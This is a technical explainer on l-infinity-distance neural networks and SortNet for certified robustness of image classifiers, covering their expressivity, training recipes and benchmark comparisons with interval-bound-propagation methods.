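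A layer of ℓp-distance neurons with d inputs can have a Lipschitz constant of d^(1/p) in the ℓ∞ norm, because changing every input by ε produces a change of ℓp length d^(1/p) · ε. Multiplying these constants across layers gives a bound for the whole network. For a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 5,120 neurons per hidden layer, Zhang and colleagues calculate a bound of about 568 at p = 8. The same formula gives about 1.05 at p = 1000.

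### Maxima and logic gates

A neuron can compute the maximum of its inputs if w is far enough to one side of them. If no input is below −c, setting every weight and the bias to −c gives

maxᵢ |xᵢ + c| − c = maxᵢ xᵢ.

With c = 1 and the inputs 0.3 and −0.8, the distances are 1.3 and 0.2, and the output is 0.3.

A weight of c instead of −c negates an input, because |x − c| − c = −x as long as x is at most c. One neuron can therefore take the maximum of any mix of inputs and negated inputs. The neuron ignores an input if the corresponding weight is near the middle of that input's range and c is large enough that the distance between them is never the largest. For example, with inputs between −1 and 1, the weights (−2, 0) and the bias −2 copy the first input.

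A single neuron cannot compute the minimum of two numbers, because a distance is convex and the minimum is not. But one neuron can compute max(−x₁, −x₂), the negative of the minimum, and a neuron in the next layer can reverse the sign.

For inputs of 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues use a bias of −1 and three possible weights:

- A weight of −1 contributes |x + 1| − 1 = x.
- A weight of 2 contributes |x − 2| − 1 = 1 − x, which is NOT x.
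- A weight of 1/2 contributes −1/2, which is never the maximum if the neuron uses at least one other input.

The neuron outputs the largest contribution, so it computes the OR of the chosen inputs and negated inputs. For example, the weights (−1, 1/2, 2) compute "x₁ OR NOT x₃". In their talk, Zhang and colleagues say the OR comes from the maximum and the NOT from the absolute value.

A standard Lipschitz network cannot do this because the inputs to each neuron share a total sensitivity of 1, whereas an ℓ∞-distance neuron has a sensitivity of 1 to the input farthest from its corresponding weight.

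### XOR in two layers

XOR, the parity function of two inputs, is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Two hidden neurons and one output neuron can compute it, all with a bias of −1. The hidden neurons have the weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2):

h₁ = max(|x₁ − 2|, |x₂ + 1|) − 1, which is "NOT x₁ OR x₂",

h₂ = max(|x₁ + 1|, |x₂ − 2|) − 1, which is "x₁ OR NOT x₂".

The output neuron has the weights (2, 2) and computes "NOT h₁ OR NOT h₂":

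y = max(|h₁ − 2|, |h₂ − 2|) − 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | max(2, 1) − 1 = 1 | max(1, 2) − 1 = 1 | max(1, 1) − 1 = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | max(1, 1) − 1 = 0 | max(2, 2) − 1 = 1 | max(2, 1) − 1 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | max(2, 2) − 1 = 1 | max(1, 1) − 1 = 0 | max(1, 2) − 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | max(1, 2) − 1 = 1 | max(2, 1) − 1 = 1 | max(1, 1) − 1 = 0 |

For inputs between 0 and 1, the same network computes

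max(min(x₁, 1 − x₂), min(1 − x₁, x₂)).

### All Boolean functions and order statistics

The same method works for any Boolean function except the one that is always 0. It starts from the function's disjunctive normal form, which for XOR is "(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂)". A neuron cannot compute an AND directly, but it can compute the AND's negation, which is an OR of the negated terms. Each hidden neuron computes one of these ORs, and the output neuron negates them and takes the OR of the results. The function that is always 0 has no ANDs, so Zhang and colleagues construct it separately, as the larger of the distances to the all-zeros and all-ones vectors, minus 1. This equals 0 at every corner of the cube.

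Two layers can therefore represent every Boolean function of d inputs, while MaxMin networks need depth proportional to d. If one output represents the function and a second its negation, the margin is 1 at every corner, which certifies a radius of 1/2, the largest possible. For a symmetric function like parity, the radius certified by a standard Lipschitz network can be limited to 1/(2d).

Order statistics also need only two layers. The k-th largest entry is a maximum of minima:

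x₍ₖ₎ = max over all sets S of k inputs of (min of xᵢ over i in S).

The minimum of any k entries is at most the k-th largest entry, and the two are equal when the set contains the k largest entries. The k-th largest entry is therefore the maximum of these minima over all sets of k entries. For example, the median of (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) is the second-largest entry. The minima of the three pairs are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and their maximum is the median, 0.5.

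The weights from the Boolean construction still work when the inputs are between 0 and 1. A hidden neuron with weight 2 for the inputs in S, weight 1/2 for the others and a bias of −1 outputs 1 minus the minimum over S. An output neuron with all weights equal to 2 and a bias of −1 then outputs the largest of these minimums.

### Approximation by pyramids

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proved that ℓ∞-distance networks can approximate every function that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm on a bounded domain. Their proof takes a maximum because a sum can break the Lipschitz bound. Classical proofs for ordinary networks use a sum, adding up many small bumps, one for each cell of a grid.

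For each sample point z, let

p_z(x) = f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞.

The graph of this function is a pyramid with its tip on the graph of f at z. Since f can't fall faster than the pyramid's sides, the pyramid never rises above f. The maximum of all the pyramids is therefore a 1-Lipschitz function that agrees with f at every sample. So if every point of the domain lies within ε/2 of a sample, the maximum is within ε of f everywhere.

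Zhang and colleagues fit this into a network only d + 2 neurons wide. In each layer, d neurons copy the input, one builds the current pyramid step by step, and the last stores the highest value so far. The theorem establishes only that the depth is finite, but the construction in the proof takes about 2d layers per pyramid because it compares two values at a time. Two layers per pyramid would be enough, since one neuron can take the maximum of all the differences xᵢ − zᵢ and the next can add the opposite differences zᵢ − xᵢ to the comparison. With N samples, the network would then have about 2N layers.

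A wide network of depth two can compute the same approximation. It has one hidden neuron for each sample, which uses the sample as its weight vector and so computes the distance to it. The output neuron has the weight f(z) + c for each sample z and the bias −c. If c is large enough, the output is the maximum of f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞ over all samples z.

In both versions, the network's size depends on the number of samples, which is again (1/ε)ᵈ for a grid on the unit cube. That is 100 samples for two inputs and an error of 0.1, and about 10⁴⁷² for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and an error of 1/4.

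### Fitting a finite dataset

Certifying a classifier on a finite training set takes far fewer neurons than matching a function everywhere. Zhang and colleagues showed that a two-layer network with one hidden neuron per training example can compute the nearest-neighbour scores. Each hidden neuron measures the distance to one example. The output neuron for a class has a large weight C for each example of that class, a weight of 0 for all others, and a bias of −C. This weight turns the distance D to each example of the class into C − D, so the maximum selects the nearest one.

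For MNIST, this takes 60,000 hidden neurons, while the MaxMin network that computes the same scores has about 94 million units in its first layer.

Zhang and colleagues see this as a fundamental advantage over ordinary networks certified with interval bound propagation. On Mirman and colleagues' three-point dataset, the nearest-neighbour network has a margin of 2 at every point, so it certifies all radii below 1. Interval bounds fail on this dataset only if one ReLU network has to cover all these radii, so the practical advantage is smaller than the example suggests.

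### When two layers are too few

The two-layer construction for the k-th largest entry has one hidden neuron for every set of k inputs. That is 352,716 neurons for the median of 21 numbers and more than 10²³⁴ for the median of 784. Size is also a problem for the majority function, the Boolean version of the median. Zhang and colleagues cite a result that no disjunctive normal form with a polynomial number of ANDs can even approximate it.

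Deeper networks avoid this by sorting. Two neurons can compare a pair of numbers, one returning the larger and the other the negative of the smaller. The next layer's weights can undo the negation, so each round of comparisons takes only one layer. Comparing neighbours in alternating pairs sorts 21 numbers in 21 rounds, using 441 neurons, plus one to select the median.

Parity benefits even more. Computing the parity of 784 inputs in disjunctive normal form requires 2⁷⁸³ ANDs, one for each corner with an odd number of ones. But combining the inputs in pairs with the XOR network takes only 20 layers and about 2,400 neurons.

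An ℓ∞-distance network that can represent every Boolean function of d inputs must be exponentially large in d, even if it is deep. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with L layers and width W can realize every labelling of a set of points only if the set has at most about L²W⁴ points, ignoring logarithmic factors. They proved this by replacing each neuron with a small ReLU network and applying a known bound for ReLU networks. A Boolean function labels the 2ᵈ corners of the cube, so an architecture that can represent all of them needs LW² to be at least about 2^(d/2). For 784 inputs, this lower bound is roughly 10¹¹⁸.

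### One coordinate at a time

Almost everywhere, an ℓ∞-distance neuron's output depends on only one of its inputs, the one farthest from its weight, and moves with it at a slope of 1 or −1. That input is itself the output of a neuron in the layer below, which again depends on only one input. Following this chain down to the image shows that, near almost every point, the whole network computes

xⱼ + constant or −xⱼ + constant

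for a single pixel value xⱼ. Which pixel value it is can change from place to place.

A standard Lipschitz network computes the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 exactly with one neuron, but no ℓ∞-distance network computes it exactly on any region, because the average has slope 1/2 in each input and each piece of the network has slope 1, −1 or 0. A large enough network can still approximate the average with many small steps. Suppose the error is at most e. Along a line on which only x₁ changes, the difference between the network and the average changes at a rate of at least 1/2 within each piece. Since this difference has to stay between −e and e, no piece can be longer than 4e. For an error of 0.01, every such line across the unit square has to cross at least 25 pieces.

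A large enough ℓ∞-distance network can approximate the average as accurately as desired, but making a standard network larger does not help it approximate the maximum. SortNet, a later architecture, adds weighted sums so that averaging does not need a large network. The dependence of ℓ∞-distance neurons on single coordinates also makes their gradients sparse, which complicates training.

### Good scores on new images

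The nearest-neighbour network certifies every training image, but it has only memorized them, and nothing in the approximation theorems says how it would do on new images. Zhang and colleagues therefore proved a separate generalization bound for two-class problems, in which the sign of a single score decides the class. With high probability, the share of new inputs that an attack of size r can get misclassified is at most the sum of two main terms and some smaller ones. One is the share of training examples without a correct score of size greater than r + δ, where δ is any number between 0 and 1. The other is of order

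LW²/(δ√n)

for n training examples.

This bound is far too loose for networks of practical size. With six layers, a width of 5,120 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the expression is about 700,000 even for δ = 1, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem also requires the width to be at least the input dimension, although Zhang and colleagues stress that the bound does not depend on that dimension. Even a two-layer network with the minimum width for CIFAR-10, 3,072, would need more than 10¹⁴ training images to bring the expression below 1.

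Training may also fail to find a good network, as Goujon cautions for ReLU networks. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the 2021 training method on CIFAR-10, only 1.62% of the training images reached the method's target margin of 80/255. Based on the distances between classes that Huster and colleagues measured, the nearest-neighbour network would reach that margin on at least 95% of the training images. The trained network had 25,600 hidden neurons and the nearest-neighbour network would have 50,000, but Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the training method.

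## How are ℓ∞-distance networks trained?

The nearest-neighbour construction proves that good ℓ∞-distance networks exist, but training rarely produces anything close to them. Training normally uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how bad the network's outputs are. In an ℓ∞-distance neuron, a slight change to almost any weight has no effect, so neither direction lowers the loss.

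### A gradient with one nonzero entry

Take a neuron with the input x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), the stored vector w = (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) and no bias. The differences have sizes 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, so the output is 0.8. A small change to the first or third weight leaves the output at 0.8, so the gradient with respect to w is

(0, −1, 0).

For an ordinary neuron that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, the gradient is (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), so training on a single example adjusts all three weights.

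The problem gets worse with depth, since each neuron also passes a gradient to only one neuron in the layer below. Zhang and colleagues first trained these networks with a hinge loss, which depends only on the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. In their six-layer network for CIFAR-10, each score passes a gradient to one weight per layer, so without normalisation, training on one image can update at most 12 of about 121 million weights. An epoch, which is one pass through the 50,000 training images, can therefore update at most 600,000 weights, or 0.5%. This agrees with their observation that direct training updated less than 1% of the parameters per epoch.

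### Raising p during training

Their remedy is to train with ℓp distances,

‖x − w‖ₚ = (|x₁ − w₁|ᵖ + … + |x_d − w_d|ᵖ)^(1/p),

and to raise p until the network is an ℓ∞-distance network. The ℓp distance approaches the largest difference as p grows, but for finite p every nonzero difference contributes. The gradient for weight wᵢ has size

(|xᵢ − wᵢ| / ‖x − w‖ₚ)^(p−1).

With p = 8, the three weights in the example have gradients of size 0.12, 0.92 and 0.0000004. The first weight now gets a useful gradient because its difference is fairly close to the largest. A layer with thousands of inputs can have many weights like it.

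On CIFAR-10, the 2021 recipe keeps p at 8 for 100 epochs, raises it exponentially to 1,000 over the next 650, and sets it to infinity for the last 50. On MNIST the three phases last 50, 300 and 50 epochs. The last phase matters because the margin certificate requires an exactly 1-Lipschitz network, which only p = ∞ provides.

Small gradients also affect the choice of settings for Adam, the version of gradient descent that Zhang and colleagues use. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so even a tiny gradient can produce a step of normal length. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a small constant to the divisor, by default 10⁻⁸. At p = 70, the gradient for the first weight in the example is about 2.4 · 10⁻⁹. If it stayed at that size, the default constant would cut the step to 19% of its normal length. With the constant of 10⁻¹⁰ that Zhang and colleagues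 recommend, the step keeps 96% of its length. They also make the influence of old gradients fade about ten times faster than usual, because gradients computed at an earlier p are those of a different function.

### Normalisation, initialisation and weight decay

An ℓ∞-distance neuron without a bias never outputs a negative number, and its average output is well above zero. If the input is all zeros and the d weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian, the output is about √(2 ln d), or about 4 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Each further layer adds a similar amount, so the values grow roughly in proportion to depth.

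Ordinary networks control such drift with batch normalisation, which subtracts each neuron's mean over a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. The division would break the Lipschitz bound, because dividing by a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, would make a neuron ten times as sensitive. Zhang and colleagues therefore only subtract the mean, and do so after every layer except the last. After training, a fixed running average replaces the batch mean and acts as a bias, which does not affect the Lipschitz constant.

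Deep networks also need a special initialisation. With random Gaussian weights, a ten-layer network reached a training accuracy of only 58.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.5% for six layers. More layers should not hurt, since the extra ones could copy their inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore initialise each layer that has equal numbers of inputs and outputs so that it nearly copies its input. They set the j-th weight of neuron j to −10 and leave the others random. The difference xⱼ + 10 is then almost always the largest, so the neuron outputs xⱼ + 10, and subtracting the mean removes the 10. With this initialisation, the ten-layer network's training accuracy rose to 68.8%. The benefit on new images was small, with a test accuracy of 57.2% for ten layers and 56.8% for six.

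The last part of the recipe is weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. The usual form shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. This controls the output of a weighted sum, but the output of an ℓ∞-distance neuron depends on the largest entries of w, not on its Euclidean length. The recipe instead penalises ‖w‖ₚ², with the same p as the distances, and changes each weight by

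−λ · (|wᵢ| / ‖w‖ₚ)^(p−2) · wᵢ, with λ = 0.005.

For p = 2 this is ordinary weight decay. As p grows, it acts more and more on the largest weight alone.

### An ordinary classifier on top

Zhang and colleagues also trained a hybrid that replaces the last distance layer with a small ordinary network, called the head. The head has one hidden layer of 512 units and no Lipschitz constraint. They did this because a 1-Lipschitz network has to satisfy the bound everywhere, even far from any real image, which is more than a certificate for real images requires.

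If no pixel value changes by more than ε, neither does any of the 5,120 values that the distance layers pass to the head. To certify a prediction, interval bound propagation then checks whether any values within these ranges could change the head's output class. On CIFAR-10, the training loss uses only the worst scores within the resulting bounds. The training radius grows from zero to 8.8/255, slightly above the 8/255 used for testing.

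The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the recipe.

| Training method | Distance layers only | With the head |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distances from the start | 7.0% | 27.8% |
| ℓp distances with rising p | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Rising p and copying layers | 32.7% | 35.0% |
| Rising p, copying layers and ordinary weight decay | 29.0% | 32.5% |
| Rising p, copying layers and ℓp weight decay | 33.3% | 35.4% |

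For the pure distance network, nearly all the improvement comes from raising p gradually. The copying layers matter mainly for the hybrid, where they add more than five points. Ordinary weight decay hurts both networks, and ℓp weight decay helps by less than a point.

The head raises certified accuracy by two points but lowers clean accuracy from 56.8% to 50.8%. With the head, the simple margin certificate also no longer applies. Because ℓ∞-distance layers did clearly better than earlier methods only with an ordinary network on top, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the architecture or its training was at fault.

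### Why the hinge loss failed

The hinge loss for an image is

max(θ − m, 0),

where m is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and θ is the target margin. For a 1-Lipschitz network and a radius of 8/255, the natural target is 16/255, since any larger margin certifies the image. The 2021 recipe used 80/255, a target that hardly any training image reached. Training for 4,000 epochs instead of 800 left the share below 2.5%.

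When almost every margin is below θ, the loss is θ minus the average margin. Training then maximises this average, regardless of the radius that the network is supposed to certify. Raising one image's margin from 15/255 to 17/255 lowers the loss as much as raising another's from 40/255 to 42/255, but only the first change increases certified accuracy at radius 8/255.

Lowering the target to a more sensible value made the results worse, even on the training images. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the ℓp distances, which raise the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant to about 568 at p = 8. To test whether the true sensitivity is close to this bound, they set p back to 8 in a trained network and attacked it at each test image. The largest change they found in the scores was on average 123 times the change in the input, and 168 times at the most sensitive image.

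At a Lipschitz constant of 120, a margin of 16/255 certifies a radius of only 0.07/255. With a low target margin, the hinge loss can therefore reach zero early in training, and stop providing gradients, while the images are still very close to the decision boundary. As p rises, the scores become less sensitive and the margins shrink, but by then the gradients are too sparse to widen them again. In the experiments, the share of images with margins above the target fell sharply once p began to rise and never recovered. A target of 80/255 keeps the network learning early in training, but the loss then does not depend on ε.

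### A loss that changes with p

The replacement loss has two terms:

λ · CE(s · g(x), y) + min(max(1 − m/θ, 0), 1).

Here g(x) is the vector of scores and y is the correct class. CE is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, which for scores z is

CE(z, y) = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_y

with K classes. It falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so it keeps enlarging margins however sensitive the network is. It also depends on the overall scale of the scores, which a 1-Lipschitz network cannot raise freely. The factor s, learned during training, supplies the scale. Removing it afterwards changes neither the predictions nor the certificates.

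The second term is a clipped hinge loss. With θ = 48/255, it is 0 for margins of at least 48/255, 0.75 for a margin of 12/255, and 1 for every misclassified image. Its gradient therefore comes only from images that the network already classifies correctly. Zhang and colleagues argue that misclassified images have little chance of becoming robust late in training, when optimisation is hardest.

The cross-entropy weight λ falls exponentially from 0.1 to 0.0005 while p rises, and is zero in the last 50 epochs. Cross-entropy thus has the most influence while the Lipschitz constant is large, and the clipped hinge gradually replaces it as the constant approaches 1. The new recipe keeps the mean subtraction and the copying layers but drops weight decay. The table compares the losses on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, each with its best settings.

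| Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 56.8% | 33.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 55.6% | 33.2% |
| Cross-entropy with a target margin | 53.4% | 34.9% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, fixed λ | 53.5% | 39.2% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, falling λ | 54.3% | 40.1% |

Most of the gain comes from combining the two terms. Letting λ fall adds less than a percentage point but makes training more reliable. Zhang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of starting and final values for a falling λ, and all gave certified accuracy above 39%. With λ fixed at 0.005, certified accuracy dropped to 37.0% and varied widely between runs. With λ = 0 throughout, the network did no better than guessing, because the clipped hinge cannot correct misclassified images.

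The new recipe trains for 1,300 epochs, but its certified accuracy is still 39.6% with the original 800, so the longer training explains little of the improvement. When p is set back to 8, the networks are as sensitive as before, with an average factor of 122. The new loss therefore works around the large Lipschitz constant of early training without reducing it.

Certified accuracy on the training images is highest with a target margin near 16/255, the value the theory suggests, but on the test images it is highest at 48/255. A network apparently needs extra margin on the training images to be certifiably robust on new ones.

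### SortNet

Better training does not change the fact that an ℓ∞-distance neuron uses only the largest difference and discards the rest. SortNet, which Zhang and colleagues introduced together with their impossibility theorems, uses all of them. A SortNet neuron computes

wᵀ sort(σ(x + b)), with |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1.

Each neuron shifts each input by its own constant, applies a 1-Lipschitz activation σ to each coordinate, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum. The weight w₁ therefore multiplies the largest value, whichever input it came from. None of the four steps can increase the ℓ∞ distance between two inputs, so any stack of these neurons is 1-Lipschitz.

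An ℓ∞-distance neuron with stored vector v is the special case where b = −v, σ is the absolute value and the weights are (1, 0, …, 0). Sorting puts the largest |xᵢ − vᵢ| first, and the weights select it. The neuron's bias can move into the next layer's shifts.

GroupSort networks are a special case of SortNet with σ(t) = t. SortNet sorts the whole layer at once, so the shifts must keep the groups apart. For example, to sort (3, 1, −2, 5) in groups of two, we can subtract 100 from the last two entries, which gives (3, 1, −102, −95). This sorts to (3, 1, −95, −102), and adding 100 back to the last two entries gives (3, 1, 5, −2), as MaxMin does. In SortNet, the shifts only add a fixed amount to each weighted sum, which the next layer's shifts can remove. A GroupSort network has no sort before its first affine layer, so SortNet uses a different large shift for each input there to keep the inputs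 in their original order.

Each neuron in SortNet has its own shifts, which avoids the interference that occurs between units in a GroupSort layer. For example, a neuron can ignore an input by shifting it so low that it always comes last, where the weight is zero.

### Replacing the sort with random masks

The separate shifts also mean a separate sort for every neuron. A layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 neurons would have to sort 5,120 lists for each image. Zhang and colleagues avoid this during training by fixing the weights at

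wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with 0 ≤ ρ < 1,

so that the network learns only the shifts. These weights add up to 1 − ρᵈ, which satisfies the constraint. They also turn the weighted sum into an average that random sampling can estimate.

If all the values are non-negative, as they are after an absolute value, the weighted sum equals the expected maximum after each value is independently set to zero with probability ρ. The k-th largest value is the maximum exactly when it is kept and the k − 1 larger values are set to zero. This happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), which is the weight w_k. If every value is set to zero, the maximum is zero and adds nothing to the expectation.

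For the values (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and ρ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the weighted sum is

0.45 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.6.

There are eight equally likely masks. The maximum is 0.9 for four of them, 0.5 for two, 0.2 for one and 0 for one, so its average is (3.6 + 1 + 0.2)/8 = 0.6.

The identity holds for one neuron with given inputs, but not for a whole network. The maximum of randomly varying inputs is on average at least as large as the maximum of their averages, so masking several layers can shift the expected output. In practice, each training step picks a random subset of the hidden neurons and trains the smaller distance network they form, with ℓp distances and a rising p as before. This resembles dropout, a common method for reducing overfitting that switches off random units. Masking two adjacent layers also reduces their computation to (1 − ρ)² of the usual amount, or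 49% for ρ = 0.3.

After training, the network has to compute the weighted sums exactly, but the weights shrink so quickly that the ten largest values are enough. At ρ = 0.3, the omitted terms add up to at most 0.0006% of the largest value. The certificate remains valid without them because a network with some weights set to zero is still 1-Lipschitz.

With ρ = 0, the practical version is an ℓ∞-distance network and can approximate the same functions. A positive ρ gives the largest value a weight below 1, but extra width can compensate for this. If the layer below contains k copies of each neuron, the copies of the largest value fill the first k places and have a combined weight of 1 − ρᵏ. For ρ = 0.3 and ten copies, the combined weight is 0.999994.

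### How much does ρ matter?

Zhang and colleagues trained SortNet on CIFAR-10 with values of ρ from 0 to 0.5, with and without an ordinary head, for the radii 2/255 and 8/255, and ran each setting eight times. Certified accuracy typically peaked near ρ = 0.3, often more than five points higher than at ρ = 0. They attribute the gain to the additional order statistics.

The comparison does not isolate that cause, because a positive ρ also introduces random masking, which may itself reduce overfitting, as Zhang and colleagues mention. The result for ρ = 0 also comes from a recipe without the copying layers that help distance networks, which do much better with their own recipe. Zhang and colleagues also cut SortNet's training from 3,000 epochs to 1,800, so that it took less total time than the distance network's 1,300 epochs. SortNet's certified accuracy was then 39.8% at radius 8/255, compared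 with 40.1% for the distance network, but it still led at 2/255, by 56.1% to 54.1%. The advantage of a positive ρ is therefore clearer at the smaller radius.

With SortNet, the ordinary head no longer makes much difference on CIFAR-10. In the median run, it raised certified accuracy from 56.2% to 56.5% at a radius of 2/255 and lowered it from 40.1% to 39.5% at 8/255.

### Convolutions and later uses

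Most of these networks are fully connected, although image classifiers usually rely on convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. Zhang and colleagues tested a convolutional distance network with an ordinary head on CIFAR-10. It certified 34.3% of the images at 8/255, about one percentage point less than the fully connected hybrid, and needed 4.6 times as many operations. They used the fully connected network's training settings unchanged, so better tuning might have helped.

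The largest SortNet is convolutional only in a limited sense, because it lacks the small local filters of ordinary convolutional networks. Its first layer uses 60 × 60 patches of a 64 × 64 image with a stride of four pixels, which gives four positions. The network in effect processes four overlapping crops, each containing most of the image, and passes the results to a shared head. Zhang and colleagues list convolutional designs as a direction for future work, along with learning ρ or the weights.

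Other researchers have since used SortNet outside image classification. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) applies it to an agent whose observations an adversary may have altered. A SortNet with absolute-value activations scores each action, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. The margin certificate then applies to the choice of action, and training can improve robustness by enlarging the margin.

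## What certified accuracy do these networks reach?

SortNet certifies 40.39% of the CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 8/255. CTBench, a 2024 benchmark, reports about five percentage points less for the best networks trained with interval bound propagation (IBP). On the other standard benchmarks, newer IBP-based methods have overtaken SortNet.

### The benchmarks

Researchers usually test certified networks on MNIST at radii of 0.1 and 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255. They usually use a radius of only 1/255 on two harder datasets with 64 × 64 pixel images, TinyImageNet (200 classes) and a downscaled version of ImageNet (1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images).

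Besides clean and certified accuracy, most papers report accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts a perturbation to increase the network's loss while keeping it within the allowed radius. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, SortNet classifies 41.50% of images correctly under PGD attack, and 40.39% are certified robust. A perfect certification method would therefore raise this network's certified accuracy by at most 1.11 percentage points.

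### Results up to 2022

The table gives results for MNIST at ε = 0.3, which Zhang and colleagues collected in the SortNet paper. CROWN-IBP is a version of IBP that uses tighter linear bounds for the output layer. COLT combines adversarial training with convex relaxations and certifies its networks with an exact but slow solver.

| Method | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupSort (MaxMin) | 97.0% | 34.0% | 2.0% |
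| COLT | 97.3% | – | 85.7% |
| IBP, 2018 | 97.88% | 93.22% | 91.79% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.18% | 93.95% | 92.98% |
| IBP, 2021 | 97.67% | – | 93.10% |
| ℓ∞-distance network, hinge loss | 98.54% | 94.62% | 92.64% |
| ℓ∞-distance network, newer loss | 98.56% | 94.73% | 93.20% |
| SortNet | 98.46% | 94.64% | 93.40% |

All the methods except GroupSort and COLT are within two points of each other. SortNet leads the better distance network by 0.2 points, or 20 of the 10,000 test images. The methods are even closer at ε = 0.1, where SortNet reaches 98.14% and both the newer distance network and the 2021 version of IBP reach 97.95%. GroupSort reaches 79.0%.

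Zhang and colleagues tested the original distance network at ε = 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. The network's certified accuracy was 77.48%, slightly below CROWN-IBP's 78.01%. With an ordinary network added as a head, the distance network reached 79.23%.

The differences are larger on CIFAR-10. The next table gives training time per epoch and certification time for the whole test set, both in seconds. CAP is an earlier method based on convex relaxations.

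| Method | Training | Certification | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 659 | 7,570 | 68.28% | 53.89% | 28.67% | 21.78% |
| COLT | 252 | about 100,000 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| IBP, 2018 | 19.0 | 2.7 | 61.46% | 44.79% | 50.99% | 29.19% |
| CROWN-IBP | 87.2 | 7.0 | 71.52% | 53.97% | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| IBP, 2021 | 70.4 | 4.0 | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
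| ℓ∞-distance network, hinge loss | 19.7 | 1.7 | 60.33% | 50.94% | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| ℓ∞-distance network, newer loss | 18.9 | 1.7 | 60.61% | 54.12% | 54.30% | 40.06% |
| SortNet | 14.0 | 8.0 | 65.96% | 56.67% | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| SortNet with head | 13.4 | 8.0 | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.13% | 39.99% |

At radius 8/255, the newer distance network and SortNet had certified accuracy at least five points higher than any IBP-trained network of the time. They also had higher clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered images. At radius 2/255, COLT beat SortNet by 3.6 points in certified accuracy and by more than ten in clean accuracy, but it took more than a day to certify the 10,000 test images, compared with eight seconds for SortNet.

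SortNet and the distance network have nearly the same certified accuracy at 8/255, and the gap is smaller than it appears in the table. The table gives SortNet 40.39%, but its median over eight runs is 40.1%. The distance network's 40.06% is a median, as Zhang and colleagues explain in their paper on the newer loss.

Comparing training times per epoch also favours the Lipschitz networks, because they need many epochs. SortNet trains for 3,000 epochs at 14 seconds each, which takes almost 12 hours. The distance network takes about seven hours to train for 1,300 epochs.

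On TinyImageNet, a larger SortNet with a head certified 18.18% of the images and classified 25.69% correctly without perturbations. IBP had certified 17.64% and the original distance network with a head 16.31%. The distance network with the newer loss certified only 11.04%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a training method that does not suit datasets with many classes. The original distance network with a head needed 156 million operations per image and certified slightly more images than a CROWN-IBP network that needed 33 times as many operations.

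On the small version of ImageNet, the larger SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 9.54% and a clean accuracy of 14.79%. Random guessing would be right for 0.1% of the images. CROWN-IBP had a lower certified accuracy, 8.73%, but a higher clean accuracy, 16.23%. Each of its training epochs took four and a half hours, compared with 12 minutes for a smaller SortNet that reached a certified accuracy of 9.02%.

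### IBP-based training since SortNet

IBP's bounds become looser as networks get deeper, and training against them restricts a network more as the radius grows. Several newer methods relax this restriction by combining IBP with adversarial attacks.

SABR first searches for a strong attack and then applies IBP only to a small box around the attacked image. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and an attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. MTL-IBP belongs to a family known as expressive losses and simply mixes the two kinds of loss,

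(1 − τ) · (loss under attack) + τ · (IBP loss).

With τ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and with τ = 0 it is adversarial training.

Any of these mixed losses may be smaller than the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove robustness. Any proof comes after training, from a verifier that splits the problem into cases. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) allowed such a verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. They retrained networks with six IBP-based methods, using the same architecture for each, corrected errors in earlier code and systematically tuned each method's settings.

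Their comparison does not include SortNet, so the next table combines figures from two papers. It gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and radius | SortNet, best version | Best IBP-based method in CTBench |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.14% (99.01%) | TAPS, 98.52% (99.16%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.40% (98.46%) | TAPS, 93.95% (98.56%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.94% (67.72%) | MTL-IBP, 64.41% (78.82%) |
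| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% (54.84%) | MTL-IBP, 35.41% (54.28%) |
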